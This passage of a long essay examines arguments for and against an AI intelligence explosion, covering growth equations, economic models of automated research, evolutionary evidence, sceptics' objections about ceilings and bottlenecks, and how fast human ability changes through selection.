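| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 122 | never |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 19.9 | never |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |

Whether *r* is just above or just below 1 makes little practical difference, although 1 is the mathematical dividing line and debates about an intelligence explosion often focus on it. Capability grows a thousandfold in 20 years if *r* is 0.9 and in 10 years if *r* is 1.1, and either would transform the world. The difference between 1.1 and 2 matters far more to anyone who has to prepare.

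Such an equation can be useful even though it must fail before it reaches infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that if the upper limit on capability is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the equation could be right about most of the rise and wrong only about its end. He points out that growth can be super-exponential without being singular. The equation above rules this out only because it assumes a power of *A*. He also argues that singular growth is impossible unless the time for each turn of the loop shrinks towards zero.

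### How economists estimate the exponent

Nobody can measure *r* directly, because no AI system yet does all the research behind its successor. Economists instead estimate how human research turns into progress, and then work out what would happen if AI supplied the researchers. They usually begin with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

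In this model, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. It is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. If *λ* is 0.6, 1% more researchers make progress about 0.6% faster. The exponent *β* (beta) is positive and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

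With a constant number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Real economies have still grown exponentially at a steady rate, which Jones attributed to population growth. In his account, technology supported a growing population, and so a growing number of researchers, which made up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

AI can change the result because researchers no longer have to be people. Suppose AI does all the research, *C* is the amount of computing devoted to it, and *A* now measures how efficiently AI software uses that computing. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

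d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If *C* stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Better software now contributes both as existing knowledge and as additional labour. Growth is singular if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Solomonoff's series is equivalent to setting *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.

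Historical data can show which of the two exponents is larger. In Jones's model, technology grows at a constant percentage rate only if the growth in researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, which requires *λ* times the growth rate of *L* to equal *β* times the growth rate of *A*. So *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If technology has grown faster than research effort, *λ* is greater than *β* and *r* is above 1.

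Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every year while research effort doubled every 18 months. Then *λ*/*β* is 1.5. If *λ* is 0.6, *β* is 0.4 and the exponent *r* is 1.2. If research effort had instead doubled every eight months, with *λ* still at 0.6, the ratio would be two-thirds, *β* would be 0.9 and *r* would be 0.7. The ratio determines whether *r* is above or below 1, but not by how much. With a ratio of 1.5 and a *λ* of 0.3, for example, *r* would be 1.1.

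Jones's ratio would differ between fields. Yudkowsky noted that Intel spent exponentially more on developing each generation of chips, but that computing power doubled faster than the spending did, which puts the ratio above 1. He also suspected that in many sciences exponentially growing effort yields only a constant amount of progress each year, which would put the ratio far below 1. Evidence that AI could improve itself explosively therefore has to come from AI research.

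Even good data on AI research would come from a period when the number of researchers grew fairly smoothly, whereas automation could multiply it almost overnight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists how to measure the returns to research outside such steady growth as an open question. The research organisation Epoch AI raises a related doubt about *λ* in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. The article calls this implausible because researchers can work at the same time only if the work divides into separate useful tasks. According to the article, automated research will probably still cause a technological explosion, but the usual way of estimating this is unreliable.

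In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff suggested instead that a machine with *n* times the capacity would be far more than *n* times as productive. Human scientists have to explain their ideas to each other in words, but the parts of a single large machine could share everything in full detail. On that view, *λ* could be above 1, which Jones's model doesn't allow. Data on human research teams can't settle this, since no human team can share thoughts this way.

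### What the recent models conclude

The economic review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) found that standard models of research and growth generally predict super-exponential growth once AI can replace human labour. This is because an economy can use its output to buy computers that run more AI workers, but it can't add people in the same way. Ord lists a 2025 article by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson among later attempts to apply such models to AI research.

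In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how much progress better software could bring, without any more chips, once AI can fully automate AI research. In their model, this depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly the returns to further software research diminish, and how far software is from the limits of efficiency. They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress at the current rate into one year.

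That is a big change, but much milder than the word "explosion" suggests. If capability now doubles every year, three years of progress in one would mean an eightfold rise instead of a twofold one. The 60% figure also applies only after AI can do all of the research, so it is not an estimate of when, or whether, AI will get there.

Growth can become explosive more easily in a model with more than one kind of research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a model with two feedback loops. In the first, research in one sector makes researchers in other sectors more productive. In the second, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would be enough alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further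 0.7% improvement through software research. By itself, this loop dies out. If better software also leads to better hardware and more funding, and these improve software by another 0.4%, the total is 1.1% and the loop sustains itself.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a simple simulation, matched to trends in AI progress, in which fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. It finds that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this, as long as automation of those tasks advances fast enough. The six years are not a forecast from today, because the simulation starts with software research that already needs no people. According to the paper, nobody has yet estimated the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in a model that includes the economic loop.

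Good had in mind machines that design more intelligent machines, but in the models based on efficiency, *A* measures how much AI labour a given amount of computing supplies. A rise in *A* means more researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks it may give a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would do so whenever that was more useful. Measuring efficiency also avoids a problem with measuring intelligence, where *r* depends on the scale. If a score grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same progress has an *r* of 1 on one scale and 0 on the other. Halving the computing needed to run a given system has a much clearer meaning. But the models then leave out whether more intelligent designers can keep producing still more intelligent ones, which was the subject of Good's argument.

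### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky looked for evidence about better minds in evolution, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the anatomy is much the same apart from a larger prefrontal cortex and many small changes. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon, so the gain in ability looks far more than fourfold.

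Natural selection produced human intelligence although it can't plan ahead and spreads even useful changes slowly. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, and doing so takes about 875 generations. If improving a brain became much harder with every step, such a weak process should have slowed drastically. Yudkowsky saw no sign of that in the fossils. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million years, and the previous one, from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, took longer.

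Yudkowsky then compared evolution with an AI that redesigns itself. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure from outside, but such an AI would apply more pressure as it became more intelligent. If constant pressure was enough for steady progress, increasing pressure should make progress accelerate. He therefore expected any self-improving AI either to get stuck early, because it was too weak to find worthwhile improvements, or to get past that point and improve faster and faster. He expected few to improve slowly and steadily.

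His second reason for thinking that the returns stayed high was the brain's energy use. A human brain consumes about a fifth of the body's energy. When neurons became more efficient, natural selection could have favored smaller brains that performed just as well and needed less food. Brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to justify the energy it used, even as the total rose.

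Culture is the most serious rival explanation. Humans have different brains from chimpanzees, but they are also far more numerous and can pass on what they learn through speech and writing. A single human without language or inherited knowledge wouldn't reach the Moon either. Perhaps a fairly small improvement in the brain took our ancestors past a threshold where knowledge could build up over generations. If so, most of the gain came from crossing that threshold, which can happen only once, so a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person could not make a similar leap.

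Yudkowsky agreed that humans had probably crossed such thresholds. But he doubted that such a young species was already 99% of the way past them, and he was "extremely skeptical" that none lay ahead. People pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, while machines would have the copying advantage that Moravec and Kurzweil described and could also rewrite their own code. He added that the printing press seems to have brought gains well beyond those of writing, which would be odd if the benefits of sharing knowledge had all arrived at once.

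This is a reasonable case for expecting more large gains, but it gives up part of the original argument. If culture explains most of the gap in ability between chimpanzees and people, that gap no longer shows how much a modest change in the brain can increase ability. Yudkowsky then has to rely on advantages specific to machines, such as copying, and the evolutionary record provides little evidence about those. The record still supports the narrower claim that brains didn't become drastically harder to improve as they approached the human level.

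Even the narrower claim assumes that selection pressure on the brain stayed fairly constant. As our ancestors came to depend more on their wits, selection may have concentrated on the brain, so a short period could have included a great deal of selection for intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted that this had probably happened, but still thought steeply diminishing returns were unlikely. A mutation with a tiny benefit usually disappears before it can spread, so if each improvement had become nearly worthless, brain evolution would have stopped. The weakness in this argument is that selection favors having more offspring than one's rivals, not intelligence as such. If slightly cleverer individuals won most of the mates, even very small mental gains would have spread. Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility for sexual selection, and it might also apply to other kinds of rivalry between people.

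Another worry is that evolving intelligence could be almost impossible even though our ancestors managed it, because only planets where it evolved have anyone to study its history. Yudkowsky answered by considering many people who each try to pick five locks within five hours, when each lock normally takes far longer than that. The few who succeed will tend to have spent about equal time on each lock, even if some locks are much harder than others. By the same reasoning, the extremely unlikely steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. Such a step might have come earlier, but it is unlikely to fall in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, because that period is so short.

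Engineers might still find the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans harder than evolution did. Yudkowsky imagined that they take eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*. He said he would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to match modern humans, since *Homo erectus* already had most of the brain's machinery and the rest was "icing on top of the cake". But this assumes that engineers build something like an animal brain and add to it. Chess programs surpassed people without resembling them, and that success didn't carry over to other abilities. Yudkowsky allowed that if the last step did turn out to be slow, it would likely be because engineers had matched what *Homo erectus* could do without building anything like its brain.

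## The case that growth will flatten or that there is no single line to cross

The arguments for steady doubling and for an intelligence explosion both depend on machine capability growing well past the human level. Many sceptics think it will flatten before then. Others think the human level isn't a point on any scale, so no growth curve can cross it.

### Growth without an explosion

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote a series of sceptical blog posts in January 2018. He began by arguing that exponential growth needn't be fast. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he gives the example of a bank account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double and never makes its owner suddenly rich. Computing power has grown much faster, by about 60% a year, or roughly ten-billion-fold over fifty years. Felten thought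 even this had not fundamentally changed human existence, because people don't value computing for its own sake, and efforts to turn it into health or happiness have sharply diminishing returns.

He also knew of no theoretical reason to expect growth that reaches infinity, and said that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that world population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and finally 1%, and that most measures of human output have sped up in the same way. Christiano accepted that growth must eventually slow, but asked whether it could first reach 10% or 100% a year. Solomonoff's equations and Jones's model with AI doing the research also provide a theoretical basis for a rising growth rate. Both must fail before they reach infinity, but the case for very fast growth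 doesn't depend on their getting that far.

His argument about the returns to intelligence is harder to answer. Like Moravec, he noticed that chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line while the computing behind them grew exponentially. Felten suggested that designing machines might be like chess, so that exponentially more intelligence makes a machine only linearly better at design. The speed of progress is then proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

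d*I*/d*t* = *k* log *I*

In Felten's model, raising intelligence from a thousand units to a million only doubles the speed of further progress. Over a time *T*, intelligence grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Felten couldn't prove that machine design works this way, but as a student of computational complexity he found it very plausible. He argued that anyone who expects an explosion has to explain why machine design doesn't work this way.

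This is a strong objection to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion was unquestionable, but it doesn't rule out machines overtaking people. *T* log *T* has no upper limit, so a machine whose ability follows that curve would still pass any fixed level, as chess programs passed the world champion. Michael Morehouse, a reader of Felten's posts, commented that machines will overtake us as long as their ability grows slightly faster than ours.

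### Where the ceiling lies

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, expects growth to stop altogether. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that natural growth always eventually follows an S-curve. On a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, the speed of growth is proportional to both the growth achieved so far and the growth that remains. A rumour spreads like this because its speed depends on how many people can pass it on and how many haven't heard it.

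Kurzweil agreed that each technology's growth levels off, but expected a new technology to take over each time. Modis answered that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

Even if Modis is right, we need to know how high the ceiling is. The table below shows a machine's score as a multiple of the human level. The machine starts at 1% of that level and at first doubles its score about once a year.

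| Year | Ceiling at 0.5 | Ceiling at 2 | Ceiling at 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.13 | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.67 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 247 | 328 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 913 | 10,486 |

With no ceiling on its capability, the machine matches people after 6.6 years. A ceiling at twice the human level delays this by one year, and one at a thousand times the human level makes no visible difference. Only a ceiling below the human level keeps people ahead. The ceiling's height matters much more after the machine catches up, because a large group of people might still compete with a machine twice as capable as any one of them, but probably not with one a thousand times as capable.

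Chess skill has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten cites research that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3,600. He thought the program AlphaZero might already be near 3,500, so he expected machine ratings to flatten within a few years. But that ceiling is far above the best human players, whose ratings are below 2,900. A player rated 700 points below an opponent scores less than 2% of the available points.

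Modis tried to estimate how high ceilings usually are. An exponential and its matching S-curve differ by 15% once the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, and he thought nobody could confuse them after that. If a trend still looks exponential at that point, about sevenfold growth remains. He also argued that a process which has achieved less than a tenth of its growth can't yet have a serious impact on society, and compared it to a young tree that a rabbit can still eat. For American oil production, transistor counts and world population, he put the "knee" at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. That leaves at most fourteenfold growth, which he didn't consider alarming.

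Whether fourteenfold growth is alarming depends on how intelligent machines are now. If they are at 1% of the human level, they will stop at 14%. If they are at 50%, even sevenfold growth will take them to 350%.

Modis's ceilings are also very uncertain, because an S-curve fitted to the early part of a trend can miss the ceiling by a very large factor. When he fitted one to world population since 1900, it levelled off below 10 billion, but when he used data from the time of Christ onwards, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, give or take 75%. Today's population is less than 2% of even the low end of that range, yet people have had a serious impact on the planet. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at 33% of the population, but it has since passed half.

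Modis also thought demand might run out. He expected people to stop wanting faster computers, as they had stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. That seems unlikely as long as more computing improves work that someone will pay for.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

The philosopher David Thorstad looked at what might slow AI down rather than at the shapes of past curves. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) called the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion "implausible". The later version, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, calls them "undersupported". In both, he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improvement will then make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. His objection would still hold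 if machines overtook people and then levelled off at twice the human level.

One of Thorstad's reasons for doubting that machine intelligence will keep growing quickly is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed for each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them.

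The economists' models already include this effect, as the exponent *β*. Thorstad's own example suggests that the extra labour from better AI could outweigh it. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or 4.2 doublings, so the ratio *λ*/*β* is about 5, well above the dividing line of 1. In Jones's model, if better chips had supplied proportionally more researchers, progress would have accelerated even though each idea was harder to find. But people did the research, and the ratio may be lower in future. Still, falling research productivity isn't enough to show that growth must slow, and in the model, growth that slows for this reason still has no ceiling.

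Bottlenecks are another reason to expect growth to flatten. If engineers can make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and that nobody could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Kelly had made a similar objection in a 2017 essay, where he used "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Cells take time to grow, so many biological experiments take months or years no matter how clever the biologist is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also doubted that thinking alone could produce better minds, because designing them takes data and trial and error.

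I find this argument convincing against an explosion that takes hours or days. It is much weaker against one that takes years, because research at ten times the present pace would still produce a decade of progress in a year. Such a bottleneck slows machines' improvement without limiting how capable they can become.

Physical limits set a ceiling on growth. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits are harder to keep cool, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to meet limits like these eventually. Engineers may find ways around some of them, but he thinks growth will slow while they search for solutions.

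The laws of physics can't limit machines to less than human intelligence, because the brain is itself a physical object and runs on about 20 watts. Ordinary chips might still be a poor way to match it, but in 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 calculations a second, which is 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the brain and 50 times Kurzweil's. If either estimate is roughly right, the largest computers would have enough raw speed to match the brain even if hardware stopped improving. People would then keep their lead only if nobody found the right programs, or if running them cost too much.

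Forecasters have also placed the hardware limit too low. In 2012, Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before Moore's law ended in the late 2020s. Intel's largest processors had about 3 billion transistors at the time, so the forecast implied a ceiling of around 25 billion. Thorstad reports that the best circuits of 2022 had 114 billion, although manufacturers reached such numbers partly by making chips larger and joining them together.

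### When more computing buys only a little more intelligence

Thorstad's most important reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every field, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved at best linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

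This makes a limit on hardware much more serious. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds 10 points to a machine's score, the machine is at 60, and people are at 100. The machine then needs 10,000 times as much computing to catch up. If chips and budgets can grow only a hundredfold more, it stops at 80, unless better algorithms make up the difference. But if people are at 75, the same hundredfold growth takes the machine past them. Linear gains carried machines past people in chess and Go, so a hardware limit would keep machines behind people only if the gap is large compared with the remaining growth in computing.

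Thorstad's critique is stronger against the philosophical arguments for an explosion. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a fairly small difference in ability explained why one designed a computer and the other designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing intelligent machines. If so, more intelligence doesn't reliably bring more of the design ability that the argument needs.

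The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines might become easier to improve as they become more intelligent. He supposed that AI systems double in capability every 18 months under a roughly constant research effort, in line with Moore's law and software progress. If the machines then do the research themselves, the growth equation has an exponent *r* of 2. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law wasn't constant, but correcting for this alone lowers *r* only to 1.8, with *λ* at 1 and a ratio of 5. His much more important objection is that Bostrom's figures come largely from hardware, and can't be used to estimate *r* for intelligence if intelligence doesn't double when hardware does.

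### Many abilities instead of one ladder

All these arguments about ceilings depend on the idea that intelligence is a quantity a machine can have more or less of, which Kelly rejects. In his view, people who place animals, humans and future machines on successive rungs of a ladder repeat an old mistake about evolution. Darwin's theory describes a branching tree in which every living species descends from an equally long line of survivors, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

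Kelly thinks human intelligence is a bundle of particular abilities that helped our ancestors survive. Machines are already better than people at arithmetic and recall, and he expects them to surpass us at much else, often by thinking in ways no animal does. But he doubts that one machine will do everything better than we do, because engineers have to make trade-offs and a tool built for every purpose is rarely the best at any. He therefore expects many kinds of new minds, and considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

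John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that any mental program that helps with one kind of problem gets in the way with others. The world is vastly larger than any brain, so a brain has to use shortcuts that throw most information away. A shortcut that works for judging faces will fail for predicting how objects fall. Tooby concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that general intelligence won't simply appear once computers have enough transistors.

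But Tooby also explained how evolution got around his law. It combined many specialised programs, which together were good at more things and bad at fewer. He said this was difficult because the brain has to select which program to rely on and translate between them. He once got stuck halfway up a cliff, where his fear of falling conflicted with his need to reach safety. Still, he thought evolution had tried only a tiny share of the possible programs, and he urged engineers to build new ones and connect them. If that works, the combination could outperform people at a great many things, even though the law still applies to each part.

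The trade-offs are also less severe for machines than for animals, because engineers can add another computer for another program, while the skull limits the size of the brain. Large language models, which mostly came later than these essays, are also a problem for Tooby's argument. One training method gives a single model the ability to translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. Its abilities are uneven, as Kelly would expect, but it didn't have to get worse at translation to learn programming.

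Kelly asked what evidence there is that human intelligence isn't the limit: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" His own examples partly answer this question. If calculators and search engines are already far beyond us at arithmetic and recall, people aren't at the maximum in those abilities. They could be at the maximum in others, such as judging character, but someone would have to argue that for each ability.

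Machines could overtake people in the ways that matter without being ahead on a single scale of ability. If they are better at the abilities that research, strategy or paid work depends on, people lose their advantage there. Kelly compares minds with physical machines. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class outdo us at running, lifting and precise cutting. Those advantages were enough for machines to take over most heavy work. Marcelo Lima, another of Felten's readers, suggested putting the best program for each human task on one chip. He thought the result would be practically indistinguishable from superhuman AI, even if it worked as differently from a mind as an aeroplane does from a bird.

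Kelly's objection still rules out a single date on which machines overtake people. Machines pass people at one ability after another, perhaps over decades, and some jobs need many abilities at once. Suppose a researcher needs five abilities, and machines surpass people at them in years 2, 4, 5, 7 and 20. Machines can't fully replace the researcher until year 20, however far ahead they are at the other four. A fast-growing score on one of the five would be a bad guide to that date. The objection also makes it unclear what "a thousand times the human level" means, a problem Thorstad also raises.

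It doesn't affect the Darwinian model, though. Human abilities may change slowly whether there are five of them or five hundred.

### What would prove the critics wrong

Felten asked why machine design would escape the diminishing returns seen in chess, and considered this a question for complexity theory.

Kelly and Thorstad both asked for a measure of performance that grows exponentially. In 2017 Kelly found no evidence that AI doubles in power at regular intervals, only that the resources spent on it do. When he asked Kurzweil, Kurzweil replied that AI improves one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kurzweil still thought his predicted date of 2029 looked comfortable. Kelly admitted that he might be wrong, and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence and find that it has no limit. Thorstad asked his opponents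 for measures with "consistent patterns of exponential increase". He also wanted those who claimed very large gains to define intelligence and explain why more of it would make machines proportionally better at designing other machines.

One candidate now is the research organisation METR's measure of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete. This length has grown exponentially. But *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that progress looks like a shallow straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The post adds that treating METR's figure as proportional to capability implies, oddly, that the step from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, was larger than all the progress before it. So METR's measure does grow exponentially,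 but Thorstad could still ask whether it measures intelligence.

Modis used a list of 28 turning points, from the Big Bang to the internet, to calculate when the next ones should come. If change were still accelerating exponentially, there would be three between 2009 and 2018. If it followed an S-curve, the next would come around 2033 and the one after that around 2078. About twenty years after his first forecasts, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three had appeared, and he took this as confirmation of the S-curve. The test is weak because he decides what counts as a turning point. He also suggested that the 2033 event could be a cluster of advances that includes AI, so the arrival of powerful AI around then wouldn't refute his forecast. A second change of the same size soon afterwards would refute it, because his curve leaves a gap of about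 45 years.

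## How fast human ability changes through genes, schooling and tools

Almost everyone in the dispute has treated human intelligence as fixed and argued about the machines. The Darwinian model is partly right, because selection changes people very slowly over long periods, but selection can work much faster over a few generations. Schooling and tools have changed what people can do faster than selection has.

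### What selection can do in a generation

Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between a trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, and its average among everyone in the same generation. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on, and its value is specific to a population and environment. Multiplying *S* by *h*² gives the response, *R*, which is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

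Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Suppose heritability is 0.5 and parents average half a point above their generation. The next generation gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. Children don't inherit the other quarter of a point because it came from causes that genes don't carry, such as luck. At that rate, a gain of 15 points takes 60 generations, or about 1,700 years if a generation is 29 years.

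Even a weak link between IQ and family size produces a differential of half a point. This happens if people who score 15 points above average have 3.3% more children than average, which is one extra child for every 15 such people when the average is two children. If they have 3.3% fewer, IQ falls by a quarter of a point per generation instead.

### Three million years of brain growth

Fossils give the longest record. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls spanning 3.19 million years. On average, brain volume grew by about 4% every hundred thousand years, roughly four times the rate Kurzweil had assumed. At that pace, brain volume doubles every 1.7 million years. The change per 25-year generation is 0.0001 standard deviations, or about 0.015 millilitres in a modern brain,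 less than a third of a drop of water.

Human brain size grew unevenly. Gingerich found that it stayed about the same until 2 million years ago, grew for half a million years, levelled off until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until the end of the last ice age. It has fallen slightly since. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* starts earlier, with brains of around 350 millilitres about seven million years ago, and also describes long periods without growth before the average peaked at 1,499 millilitres.

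Gingerich also estimated that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations in a single generation, in either direction. That is more than a thousand times the long-term rate and about the same as biologists measure in living species. If every change had been towards larger brains, the whole increase would have taken about 87 generations, or 2,200 years. Part of the 0.15 is probably noise, since the series averages fewer than three skulls per date. Still, the estimate suggests that selection can act quickly, and that evolution is slow over long periods mostly because short-term changes cancel out.

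Researchers disagree about whether brain growth sped up. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls, repeating the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree because the dates and relationships are uncertain. They found that brains grew gradually within each species and faster in later ones, which fits a feedback between larger brains and culture. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues instead that the growth was too irregular for a gradual process within species. If Püschel and colleagues are right, the fossils support Yudkowsky's reading of evolution, but even the faster growth was extremely slow compared with technological change.

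### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Unlike skulls, which show only brain size, DNA from old bones can show selection on genes linked to brain function. Geneticists summarise these genes in a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait, such as years of schooling, in people alive today.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the neighbouring Near East, with new data for 10,016 of them. Migration is the main difficulty in such work. If newcomers replace a region's inhabitants, the genes found there change even when those genes don't lead anyone to have more children. For each of 9.7 million variants, the researchers therefore tested whether when people lived helped predict who carried it, after allowing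 for how closely everyone in the sample was related. This correction eliminated what had seemed to be an enormous change in the genetic score for height.

The genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations (standard error 0.12) over ten thousand years, or about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, and the score has barely changed since.

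Genetic scores capture only a small part of what makes people differ, so a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in a score implies a smaller rise in ability than the 11 IQ points that 0.74 standard deviations of IQ would represent. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used a score that explained 3.74% of the variation in Icelanders' schooling. One standard deviation of that score corresponded to 3.8 IQ points, whereas one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points.

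Part of the link between a child's genetic score for education and their school results comes from families, not from the child's own genes. Parents with high scores tend to raise their children differently, and people tend to have children with partners like themselves. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* studied 1,095 families and found that the link between a child's score and school results at 16 fell by 34% after accounting for both parents' scores.

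Akbari and colleagues also point out that most of the selection took place in societies without writing, where nobody could have measured test scores, income or schooling. The variants linked to higher test scores today overlap heavily with those linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on diet or health. The researchers warn against treating selection on variants linked to a trait as evidence of selection on the trait itself. They found no sign of selection on brain volume.

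The evidence for the genetic change itself looks fairly solid. Akbari and colleagues found the same trend for years of schooling using weights from East Asian studies, where leftover traces of West Eurasian migration could not create a false trend. Weights from within-family studies, which also avoid that problem, gave much weaker evidence in the same direction. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (Mikhailova, 2023) reviews an earlier comparison of 827 ancient genomes that also found a rising genetic score for intelligence after farming began.

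How much ability changed, if at all, is unknown. The naive figure of 11 points could be too high for the reasons above, or too low because the score misses most of the relevant genes. But 11 points in ten thousand years is 0.03 points per generation, and ten times that is still only a third of a point.

### Selection today

Kong and colleagues linked the genes of 109,120 Icelanders to a national family tree, which let them count each person's children directly. For each standard deviation higher on the genetic score for education, women had 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer, mainly because they started families later. They estimated from this and from the scores of people born between 1910 and 1990 that the average score was falling by 0.010 standard deviations per decade. That is about 0.03 standard deviations per generation, since Icelandic parents were about 29 years old on average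 when their children were born.

The measured fall is equivalent to 0.038 IQ points per decade, or 0.11 per generation. The researchers then assumed that the genes missing from their score behave like those it includes, and that together they explain 30% of the variation in schooling. This raised the estimate to 0.30 points per decade, or almost 0.9 per generation. The larger figure is an extrapolation, but they tested the method by comparing their score with a weaker version of it. The estimated decline grew between the weaker score and the full one by about as much as they had predicted.

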